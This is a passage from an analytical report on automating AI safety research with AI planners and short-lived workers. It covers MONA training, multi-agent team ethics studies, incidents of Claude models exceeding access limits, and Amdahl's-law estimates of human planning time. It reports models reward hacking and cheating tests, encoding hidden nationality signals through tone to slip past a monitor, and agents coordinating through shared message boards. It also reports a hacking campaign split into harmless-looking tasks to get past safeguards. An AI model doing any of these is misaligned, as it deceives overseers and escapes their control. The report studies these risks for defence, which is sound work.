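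The example assumes that the person can recognise a good next step. That is reasonable for many business decisions, but less so for choosing what to measure in research, where there is usually no definite test. Carlsmith raises this doubt himself. He also warns that developers may be unable to control which aims a model ends up with, that somebody could easily turn a powerful short-term agent into a long-term one, and that companies may train AIs on long-term goals anyway because those AIs work better.

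### Rewarding a step before anyone knows how it turned out

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method meant to produce planners of this kind. The method addresses reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward through behaviour its developers wouldn't want.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model to choose the action with the highest total reward from that point on:

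*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the current step, *r*₂ the reward for the next one, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A step that looks useless now can earn a high total if it sets up a large reward later. An AI trained on this total can find brilliant strategies, but it can also find ways to tamper with the later rewards.

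MONA keeps the reward for the current step, drops all the later ones and adds an approval score:

*r*₁ + *a*₁

The approval score *a*₁ is an overseer's judgement of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The model takes a step, the overseer scores it before seeing what it leads to, and training adjusts the model using only that score. The model then observes the result, takes another step, and receives a separate score for it. A research planner trained this way could still read an experiment's results and change its plans, but the results wouldn't change its reward for having proposed the experiment.

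Suppose developers train the planner in the deception project on two steps. It first chooses a definition of deception, then reports how well the training method did. For simplicity, the only reward for the report is the measured success, and later rewards count in full (γ = 1).

| Definition | Overseer's approval | Measured success | Ordinary total | MONA score for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
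| False statements only | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| False statements and misleading omissions | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours the narrow definition because an easier test makes the project look successful. MONA doesn't count that later success towards the choice, so it favours the broader definition. But if the overseer also forgot about omissions and scored the narrow definition 0.8 and the broader one 0.6, MONA would favour the narrow one too.

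Farquhar and colleagues tested something very close to this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model now long out of date. The model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

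This result is encouraging for a planner that chooses its own measure. The overseer didn't have to detect the trick, and both models received the same scores for each step. The only difference was that, under MONA, the score for the code didn't reward the model for choosing easy tests.

The researchers also used a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) recalculated the hacking and success rates from the original team's data on neural-network agents. Agents with ordinary training hacked the reward 91.5 percent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 percent of the time. MONA agents hacked the reward 0 percent of the time and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of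 the time.

### What short-sighted training gives up

MONA lowers performance almost by definition, since the model no longer learns from what works. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included Move 37, which experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would probably never have produced that move, because no overseer would have approved it. A research planner trained with MONA might likewise never learn to propose an experiment that looks pointless to everyone but turns out to matter.

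For this reason, and because they thought people could still catch most reward hacking in other ways, they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They expect it to become useful when people can no longer reliably judge outcomes.

How much is lost also depends on who gives the approval. In the grid world, the overseer's approval came from a policy that already did the task correctly, and no research project has such an overseer. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents had to look several steps ahead to do well, but the hacking returned when they looked too far ahead. Even with a lot of noise, a range of horizons in between still worked.

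Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, which predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour or to a hack. The best version produced no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to insufficient training, which is plausible because this run had 1,536 training steps and the original had about a million. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence, because an agent that had barely learned to move boxes had little chance to learn how to block a camera first.

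MONA doesn't stop a model from gaming a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. It could also earn approval by misleading the overseer about a step's consequences. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do serious damage on its own. This is difficult in planning, because a single step, such as choosing a definition, can misdirect a whole project.

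MONA removes one reason for ordinary training to create long-term aims, but it doesn't remove those that come from elsewhere, such as from a character developers deliberately gave the model.

### Would planners with long-term goals win anyway?

If AIs that plan for the long term are much better than those that don't, competition may push developers to build them whatever the risk. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (November 2022) that long-term planners would not be much better. They expected AI to have a much greater advantage in work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, than in devising strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried them out.

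Barak and Edelman's thought experiment compares a company that has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers to one run entirely by AI. They doubt that the second would have a large advantage, because the real world is chaotic. The further ahead anyone predicts, the less extra intelligence helps, and beyond some point even the cleverest forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

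Research is also hard to predict, although neither of them says this about research. The two-year plan for the deception project might be obsolete after the first week of results. If so, a planner that had kept the plan in mind for six months would have little advantage over a new planner that read those results.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Men who later led companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and future doctors about 1.2, but the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that setting long-term strategy depends less on intelligence.

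Christiano replied that almost nothing follows from these figures. Executives are still well above average, they rely on experience and on abilities that such tests measure poorly, and companies don't choose them perfectly. If anything, he thought, their high pay suggests their abilities have a large effect.

He agreed, however, that AI's comparative advantage would probably be in short, well-defined work, and that deliberately building narrow systems could postpone the most dangerous problems. He mainly disagreed with the claim that short-term systems cannot have long-term goals, and described two ways they might acquire such goals without anyone wanting a long-term planner.

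One argument starts with an AI that writes software. Its developers could judge the code by reading it and asking the AI for explanations, or by running it for an hour. Running it is so informative that they will be tempted to reward the AI for the results. But this also rewards code that hides errors, deletes complaints or tampers with the logs. Suppose the developers discover such tampering a month later and train the AI not to do it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that someone would discover within a month. In the second case, the developers have unintentionally lengthened the AI's horizon from an hour to a month.

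In the discussion that followed, one objection was that businesses would notice such tampering because it would harm them directly, whereas pollution mostly harms others. Christiano agreed that they would notice, but he worried that they would respond with more training, which would make the visible problem disappear whether or not it had removed the cause.

His other route leads to schemers. A model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to perform well in training, because doing so keeps training from changing its goal. Good performance therefore doesn't show that a model has only short-term goals. A counterargument was that such a model has to do extra reasoning in every episode to get from its real goal to doing the task well. Christiano put the chance of serious trouble at about 40 percent for the first route, which he called a wild guess, and 25 percent for the second.

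Barak's answer was to split up the work and give each AI a simple measure. For example, an engineer might say a change makes a website faster by a certain amount, and managers can check that without understanding the code. Christiano also expected developers to split up the work and have AIs check one another. But he compared the result to people with no technical knowledge supervising the senior engineers who build Amazon, when each engineer cares only about looking good that day. He was fairly optimistic that this could work to some extent, but thought nobody knew how far.

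Barak and Edelman also noted that reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games. That has changed, and in 2025 Farquhar and colleagues described multi-step reinforcement learning as an increasingly common way to train language models. Developers therefore have more opportunities to reward a planner for distant results and, as Christiano's software example shows, a commercial reason to do so. MONA is meant to avoid such rewards, and the more performance it loses by doing so, the more tempted developers will be to use them.

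### What a working planner stores

Even if every planner has a short horizon, something has to connect one session to the next. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes how this works in Claude Research. A lead agent analyses the user's question, chooses a strategy and creates other agents to search for different parts of the answer. It combines their results, then either finishes or sends out more agents. In this report's terms, the lead agent is a planner with short-lived workers.

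The lead agent begins by saving its plan to an external memory, because the model can take in only 200,000 tokens at once (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Beyond that limit the system cuts some of the text, which could include the plan. If forty workers each returned 10,000 tokens, the total would be 400,000, twice the limit.

For very long tasks, Anthropic had agents summarise each completed phase and store the essential information before starting the next. An agent close to its context limit can start a new agent with an empty context and hand over the work, and agents can read the plan back from memory. The agents that Chen and colleagues ran in August 2026 also began each session from a file of earlier attempts. A planner that seems to work continuously may therefore already be a series of short-lived agents that pass on notes.

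The lead agent's instructions to its workers also contain part of the plan. Each worker needs an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Anthropic's early lead agents gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both looked into 2025 supply chains.

Workers can also save long results as files and send the planner only a reference to them. This avoids the errors that arise when each agent retells what the last one said. But parts of the project's record may then never pass through the planner, and someone who reads only the planner's notes will miss them.

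Anthropic designed this system for performance. On its own research tests, a system with a Claude Opus 4 lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 workers did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone, though such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. The design shows that planning can continue after the planner loses its context, so premise 3 is false if it means that one instance has to run throughout. But planning can continue because the plan is stored, and a chain of short-lived planners that all follow the same stored plan might behave much like one long-lived planner.

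### How notes can carry a hidden purpose

A chain of planners should be easier to supervise than one agent reasoning privately, because people can read the planners' notes. But another MONA experiment shows why reading the notes may not be enough.

Farquhar and colleagues had the model assess invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In effect, the model was writing notes for the second step. A second AI read everything the model wrote and penalised any mention of nationality, even an indirect one. In the training data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time.

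With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the decisions changed. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, two applicants each earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model's rewrite presented this as a point in the Welsh applicant's favour, but for the English applicant it included a warning that she had very little left over. Either description would look normal to someone who hadn't seen the other.

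The MONA model didn't hide a message in the rewritten text. Its reward for that text didn't depend on the later decision, so hiding a message there wouldn't have increased the reward.

The hiding also happened when the reader wasn't learning to cooperate. In a variation, the researchers kept the reader, the model that made the decisions, fixed and based the approval of each rewritten text on the decision it led to. The writer learned to sway the reader through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

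For a chain of planners, this suggests that how developers train the sessions matters more than the time limit. If they reward Monday's planner for what Friday's planner achieves, they are training the chain as one agent, and Monday's notes may come to contain whatever steers Friday's planner, including things people can't see. A participant in a discussion of factored cognition similarly argued that limiting each run to ten minutes matters less for safety than making sure each run only answers its question, because coded messages could get around the time limit.

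The loan experiment is small, and the researchers designed it so that hiding nationality would be advantageous. It shows that AI planners can learn to leave hidden messages through standard training, without anyone suggesting it, but it doesn't show how often they do so in practice.

### When is a record more than a record?

A project file can be harmless. A laboratory notebook, for example, lets a new researcher continue the work but has no goals of its own. Such a file differs from the memory of a persisting agent in who can read it, who can edit it, and whether a new reader would change the plan.

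Being able to open a planner's notes isn't enough to understand everything they convey. In the loan task, the monitor read every word and missed the message. Developers could leave less room for such messages by restricting notes to fixed entries, such as income and expenses, or experimental settings and scores. But then a planner couldn't pass on a vague suspicion, for example that the model's evasive answers deserve a closer look. Developers could also use the researchers' test, changing one detail that shouldn't matter and checking whether the next planner's decision changes.

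Editing the plan gives a person control only if the correction lasts. Suppose a person replaces the narrow definition of deception in the project file with a broader one. If the next planner uses the new definition, the person is in control of the plan. If it restores the old one from the workers' instructions or the scoring code, the plan is also stored in places the person didn't edit. This could be a mistake, since old code often stays in place after a plan changes. But a planner that repeatedly undid such corrections would be resisting control in the way people fear from a long-lived agent, even if no session lasted longer than an hour.

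Developers could test whether a fresh reader would change course by giving several new planners the project's results without the previous planner's recommendation, and giving others the complete file. If the two groups make similar decisions, they are basing them on the evidence. If planners with the complete file follow the recommendation even when the results contradict it, they are relying on the file instead. Some of the fresh readers should be people or different models, because all sessions of one model share the same training and could share a hidden aim without writing anything down. If they did, their agreement would prove little.

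Failing this test wouldn't prove there was a hidden agent. The programmers in Ought's longest relay passed on the same bug without any common purpose. A fresh planner also shouldn't reconsider everything, because research needs persistence too. In Station, though, the persistence came partly from a rule that people had written and could change, and didn't depend on any agent's determination to continue.

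## What risk stays with the planner, and what do short-lived workers prevent?

Premise 4 is that dangerous autonomy comes with a planner's capability, discretion and persistence, and premise 5 is that shortening the workers' lives does not change such a planner. Together they imply that most of the danger lies in the project's most demanding job, though a job's difficulty does not determine how dangerous it is.

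### Is the hardest work the most dangerous?

Proving mathematical conjectures was some of the hardest work AI did in 2026, but it put hardly anyone at risk because people or a computer can check a proof before anyone relies on it.

By contrast, on 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and performing them. It submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The job took very little skill, but it gave the model access to real forms that people read.

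How dangerous an AI is therefore depends on its aims, its access and whether anyone can check it, as well as its ability. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview similarly covers how people use the model and what it tends to do, as well as what it can do. Anthropic called the model its most capable, but did not believe it had dangerous coherent goals that would raise the main risks it assessed.

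Suppose the deception project could use either of two planners. One is brilliant but can only write proposals, and a person reads each one before any worker starts. The other is mediocre but can start workers, spend the budget and edit the scoring code without asking. The mediocre planner could easily do more damage because it has more access. Premise 4 omits access, although developers can change a planner's access much more easily than its ability.

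A defender of the premise could reply that a planner's access tends to grow with the job. If forty workers each finish a task every four hours, the planner has 240 results a day to act on. A person who spent five minutes approving each decision would need 20 hours. Developers in a hurry would be tempted to let the planner act alone, and a planner that began by writing proposals would then have the autonomy that premise 4 describes. This is a good reason to expect dangerous planners, but it depends on commercial pressure, not on the difficulty of planning.

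### Planner, worker and combination risk

The earlier calculation divided risk between the planner (*P*) and the workers (*W*). It left out harm that appears only when the parts come together. With that included, there are three kinds:

- **Planner risk (*P*)** is harm from the planner's decisions, which could happen even if every worker did its task well.
- **Worker risk (*W*)** is harm that a worker does in its own session, against the planner's wishes.
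- **Combination risk (*C*)** is harm that no single part would have caused alone, such as when two workers each assume that the other is checking for mistakes.

If short lives reduce worker risk from *W* to *w*, they remove this share of the total:

(*W* − *w*) / (*P* + *W* + *C*)

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real project. The table shows two invented projects in which making the workers short-lived removes nine tenths of the worker risk and changes nothing else.

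| | Planner | Workers | Combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First project, long-lived workers | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| First project, short-lived workers | 70 | 2 | 10 | 82 |
| Second project, long-lived workers | 30 | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| Second project, short-lived workers | 30 | 6 | 10 | 46 |

The same precaution removes 18 percent of the risk in the first project and 54 percent in the second. It could also backfire, because shorter sessions mean more tasks and more places where the parts can fail to fit together. The benefit disappears if combination risk rises from 10 to 28 in the first project, or to 64 in the second.

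Limits on the workers also restrict a planner that acts through them, but the sum follows premise 5 and treats planner risk as fixed. Suppose 40 of the 70 points of planner risk in the first project are harms that need workers, such as breaking into another computer, and the limits on workers prevent a quarter of these. Planner risk then falls by 10 points, and the total reduction is 28 percent instead of 18. The other 30 points are harms the planner does by misleading people, for example with a bad definition of deception, and limits on workers don't reduce them.

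Short lives can also make a bad planner more dangerous. A worker that stayed for months might notice that its tasks added up to something harmful, but a worker that sees one task for four hours is much less likely to. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a 2025 case in which a hacking group used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to other instances of Claude. Splitting the campaign got the work past safeguards that might have stopped the campaign as a whole.

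### How an honest planner can give false reassurance

A planner can do serious harm without a hidden aim. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assume that the AI doing the research is not scheming, and argue that it could still help persuade a company to release a dangerous model.

They consider a programme in which each generation of AI helps assess the next. People and AI agents collect evidence about the new model and combine it into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the model isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor.

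Producing the estimate involves fuzzy tasks, but fuzziness alone isn't the problem. It is hard to state exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people can tell reliably whether an AI has found one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks on which human judgement is itself systematically wrong. These include:

- steering research, which means judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole covers enough
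- deciding what a test result implies about the property that people care about
- combining pieces of evidence whose uncertainties are related

These are all the planner's work. If an AI is trained to do this work by being rewarded for answers that people approve of, it learns to avoid the mistakes they notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones they miss. Some may also be unlike any that a person would make. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who looked only at the results would not notice the mistake.

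Researchers in other sciences have made such mistakes and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to recover, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

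### What ten correct papers can prove

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem of related evidence with ten AI-written papers, each supporting the conclusion that the next model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent papers would.

An invented example shows how much less. Suppose that the model is equally likely to be scheming or not, and that each paper reports one test. A model that isn't scheming passes 90 percent of the time. A schemer passes only 30 percent of the time if the theory behind the test is right, but 90 percent of the time if it is wrong, because the test then can't tell the two apart. There is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong. The probability that a schemer passes one test is

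0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36

A pass is therefore 0.9 / 0.36 = 2.5 times as likely from a model that isn't scheming. If the model passes ten tests that rest on ten unrelated theories, these ratios multiply, and the odds against scheming are 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,537 to 1. If all ten tests rest on one theory, they all fail together when it is wrong, and the odds are only

0.9¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 10 to 1

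| Theories behind the ten tests | Odds against scheming | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, one for each test | 9,537 to 1 | 0.01% |
| Two, with five tests each | 93 to 1 | 1.1% |
| One | 10 to 1 | 9.1% |

A planner that overlooked the shared theory would put the chance of scheming at 0.01 percent when it was about 9 percent. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly help, because none of them would make the theory more likely to be right. Basing five of the ten papers on a second theory would reduce the chance to about 1 percent.

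Each of the ten workers could have run its test properly and correctly reported evidence of 2.5 to 1. The planner made both mistakes. It based every test on one theory and then multiplied the results as if they were independent. Someone who checked the papers one at a time would approve all of them.

Limiting the workers' sessions doesn't help with this, and dividing the work may make it worse. A worker that sees only one paper can't notice that the other nine share its theory. Copies of one model also share their training, so all ten workers may make the same mistake even if they never communicate.

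Bowkis and colleagues consider several remedies. Someone could select a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but the result would then depend entirely on who selects them. The planner could divide the assessment into smaller judgements, which helps if people can make those more reliably than they can judge the whole. It isn't yet known whether they can, and current methods don't include a way to recombine related probabilities. Safety engineers sometimes draw a network of which pieces of evidence depend on one another, but it shows only the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

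The paper makes an argument and doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people make them too, but expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. If they are right, *P* is large, though not for the reason in premise 4. The AI doesn't have to be persistent or autonomous for this risk to arise. An AI that combined the ten papers in one hour and then stopped running could give the same false reassurance, so replacing a long-lived planner with a series of short-lived ones wouldn't remove the risk.

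### When the work is divided and nobody watches the whole

Combination risk has more direct evidence. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to teams of AI agents and to single agents running the same model. In every task, a more harmful answer could bring a better business result.

In ten tasks, an AI consultancy had to write a business proposal. These tasks were based on conduct that US federal agencies had taken action against, such as discriminatory lending. The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director or web search intern and exchanged emails, and one of them wrote the final proposal. In the other two tasks, a manager agent on a software team split the work among coding agents, which approved one another's code. One program had to recommend news articles, and the other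 had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Each answer received a business score and an ethics score, both between 0 and 1. For the consultancy, AI judges scored ethics against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's.

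| Task | What the ethics score measured | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten consultancy proposals | Agreement with the principles for Claude | +0.550 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | Share of misinformation recommended | +0.087 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | Share of sepsis cases missed | +0.163 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

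With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics in all three kinds of task. In one scenario, a bank wanted higher profits from consumer loans and pointed out that poorer customers, who often refinance and pay late fees, were the most profitable. The single agent refused to target them and proposed a programme to improve customers' finances. The team suggested finding customers through low-income postcodes, automatically offering them refinancing, and preparing a defence of this for regulators. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

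Single agents refused more often, and refusals earn high ethics scores, but this explains only about 22 percent of the consultancy gap. On the judges' original seven-point scale, the gap was 2.92 points, and it was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them also gave the single agents higher ethics scores, averaging 0.72 against 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, so there is no measure of how much raters would have agreed.

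### Did dividing the work cause the difference?

The transcripts suggest that it did. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation for a system that would keep misinformation low, while another wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be misinformation first. Neither saw the other's work. Misinformation made up 88 percent of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20 percent of the single agent's. The failure was at an interface, because the agents never agreed on how a high misinformation score should affect an article's rank.

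In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, just did their work. Some agents that hadn't raised concerns ignored emails from those that had, and later stopped writing to them.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate dividing the work as the cause. A team also has more agents, which exchange messages, and it can continue if one of them refuses, whereas a single agent's refusal leaves no proposal. Shen and colleagues reduced some of these differences by asking the single agent to simulate a discussion among the consultancy's roles and by giving single coding agents more attempts.

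They also tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different lines of communication, but these changes had little effect on the gap. On the software tasks, Opus 4.1 teams of every size had lower ethics scores than single agents, while with Opus 4.5 the scores fell as the teams grew. If dividing the work more finely were the main cause, larger teams should have done worse more consistently.

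The choice of model mattered more. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared on the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same on the news task. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, but this is only partly reassuring because GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics even when it worked alone. So dividing the work doesn't always make the result worse.

A better test would be to give two teams the same tasks, but state the ethical constraint in every task for only one team. If that closed the gap, a planner could prevent much of the harm by adding a sentence to each worker's instructions. If it didn't, the messages between agents would be a more likely cause, and short-lived workers that report only to the planner might avoid the problem.

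The study also shows that a worker that isn't told the purpose of its task can't object when the project is harmful.

### What a worker can do in one session

The clearest recent evidence about worker risk comes from AI agents that took unwanted actions while doing bounded tasks. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic flaw in a website's software, submitted a sensitive form, or worked around access restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered the cases much less severe than incidents it had reported that summer.

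A four-hour limit does little to prevent actions like these, since a model can submit a form in seconds and doesn't need long-term aims to do so. Anthropic had already observed that models were willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite an extreme case in which Claude Opus 4.7, faced with impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. A planner can't always tell beforehand which tasks are impossible, so some of the forty workers may be given one.

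It is hard to say how common serious incidents are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

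Four in 481 million is a very low rate, but most of those models never had the opportunity. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts, or about 2 percent, showed enough sign of internet access for Claude to review them more closely. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with both internet access and a reason to use it, asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network with the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent.

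Neither figure measures the risk from an ordinary research worker. A worker that scores saved conversations needs no internet access, and most of these actions would be impossible without it.

Anthropic's remedies also targeted access and checking. The company cut live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, an automatic filter, that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task shortens the worker's life, but because of what the worker did, not because a time limit ran out.

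### What the time limit adds

The plan for short-lived workers combines several limits, and the time limit is only one of them.

| Limit on the worker | What it can prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The session ends after four hours | Waiting for a week when nobody is monitoring; resisting shutdown on the second day | Harm that takes minutes |
| No memory of earlier sessions | Building on access gained last month | Messages left where a later worker can find them |
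| Access only to the files for the task | Actions on outside systems | A false result returned to the planner |
| A small result that someone checks | Mistakes visible in that result | Correct results that the planner combines badly |

Short sessions limit workers' memory less than it seems, because workers that can leave messages for one another have a shared memory. Anderson describes incidents at OpenAI and AISI in which separate instances coordinated through places they could all write to. OpenAI cleared one such message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set up another.

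Even if every worker stops on time, the project continues as long as a planner or a stored plan keeps starting new sessions. Anderson cites research showing that agents that individually accept correction can resist it as a group. To stop the project, people need to be able to prevent new sessions from starting.

The time limit is most useful against slow harms, such as gradually collecting passwords or winning a supervisor's trust over several months. The incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about these harms because most came from tests too short for them to develop. This lack of evidence is a reason to keep the limit, but it also makes the size of the benefit uncertain.

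Expecting a timer alone to cut worker risk by 90 percent therefore seems optimistic. If it cut worker risk by only 30 percent, the total risk in the second invented project would fall by 18 percent instead of 54. A 90 percent cut is more plausible if each worker also has no internet access, no place to leave messages and only the files it needs. Those limits would also restrict what a scheming planner could do through its workers, though the planner could still give them all the wrong definition of deception.

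## Could people do the framing and splitting themselves?

The most direct reply to the argument is to make the planner a person. Then no AI would need wide discretion or a long life, and the planner risk *P* would come only from human mistakes and bad intentions. The main drawback is that people are slower, and speed was the reason for using AI.

### What a slow planner costs

Suppose a project takes one unit of time when people do everything. A fraction *f* of the work stays with people. AI does the rest *s* times faster, which takes (1 − *f*)/*s*. The whole project speeds up by

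1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper on computing by Gene Amdahl.

| Share of the work that stays human (*f*) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 50 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

This creates a dilemma for anyone who accepts premise 1 and wants a human planner. If choosing, framing and splitting problems make up 80 percent of the work, even infinitely fast workers make the project only 1.25 times as fast. If they make up 10 percent, a person can do them and the project can still go 8.5 times as fast, but then premise 1 looks false. The larger their share of the work, the less a human planner gains from AI workers, and the more tempting it becomes to let an AI do the planning too.

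But the dilemma depends on what "difficulty" means. The formula measures how long planning takes, while the safety argument works only if planning requires rare skill. Suppose a person needs four hours to plan the deception project, and the forty tasks would take people 160 hours. If AI workers do the tasks 50 times as fast, the total falls from 164 hours to 7.2, a speed-up of about 23. The speed-up is the same even if only a few people in the world could do the planning well.

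Checking the results may take longer than planning. If the planner spends half an hour on each of the forty results, that adds 20 hours and the speed-up drops to 6.

The formula also explains why human planners may not keep the job. With *s* = 50, cutting the human share from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the speed-up only from 1.2 to 1.4. Cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the speed-up from 4.6 to 8.5, and removing the last tenth raises it to 50. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) expect these growing gains to push companies to automate the remaining human steps, especially if they think an early lead could become permanent.

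### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *f* as fixed, but AI could also help people plan. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) guesses that using AI as a sparring partner might roughly double progress on turning vague worries into precise questions. If half the work is planning and people do it twice as fast, the overall speed-up rises from 2.0 to 3.8. Making the workers ten times faster instead would barely change the original 2.0.

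On the other hand, *f* could grow, because workers that finish in an afternoon produce more results to interpret, and the planner may have to revisit the definition after each surprising one.

The formula also assumes that people and AI take turns. Carlsmith points out that AI could carry on with the research while people evaluate it and step in only when they find a problem. This saves waiting, but if people have to evaluate everything, the speed-up still can't exceed 1/*f*.

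Finally, the formula assumes that faster results don't improve the framing. In practice they could, because a planner can try a definition on a few conversations before committing to it. Fast workers can also correct a mistake quickly, but only if somebody notices it. If the planner finds out that the definition ignores misleading omissions, the workers can redo all forty tasks in 3.2 hours.

### How much stays human in AI companies

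Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. If that is right, and the rest goes 50 times as fast, the formula gives at least a ninefold speed-up. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 of the company's research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

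People may still account for most of the elapsed time. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite, Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. This could happen even if people did little of the work. With *s* = 50, people who kept only 7.4 percent of the original work would take up 80 percent of the new total time. But a session may be waiting just because somebody is in a meeting, so the waiting time doesn't measure how long planning takes.

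Pistillo and colleagues divide AI development into doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions, and find that companies have delegated decisions least. People still set broad directions and approve the most consequential steps, such as releasing a model. Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February 2026. "Leads" means only that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise and approve the output. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, cites a risk assessment by the evaluator METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

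These companies therefore already use a version of the human planner. They keep the human share of the work small partly by reviewing very little. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week for possible misbehaviour, and people read about 50 of them. Reading all 100,000 at ten minutes each would take more than 400 people working full time. The reviewers are looking for harmful actions, so checking the quality of the research would take more time.

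An average can also hide a project that people have stopped directing. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report any line of research in which AI leads every task, since people could still be involved in most of the company's other work.

### The client who doesn't know what to ask for

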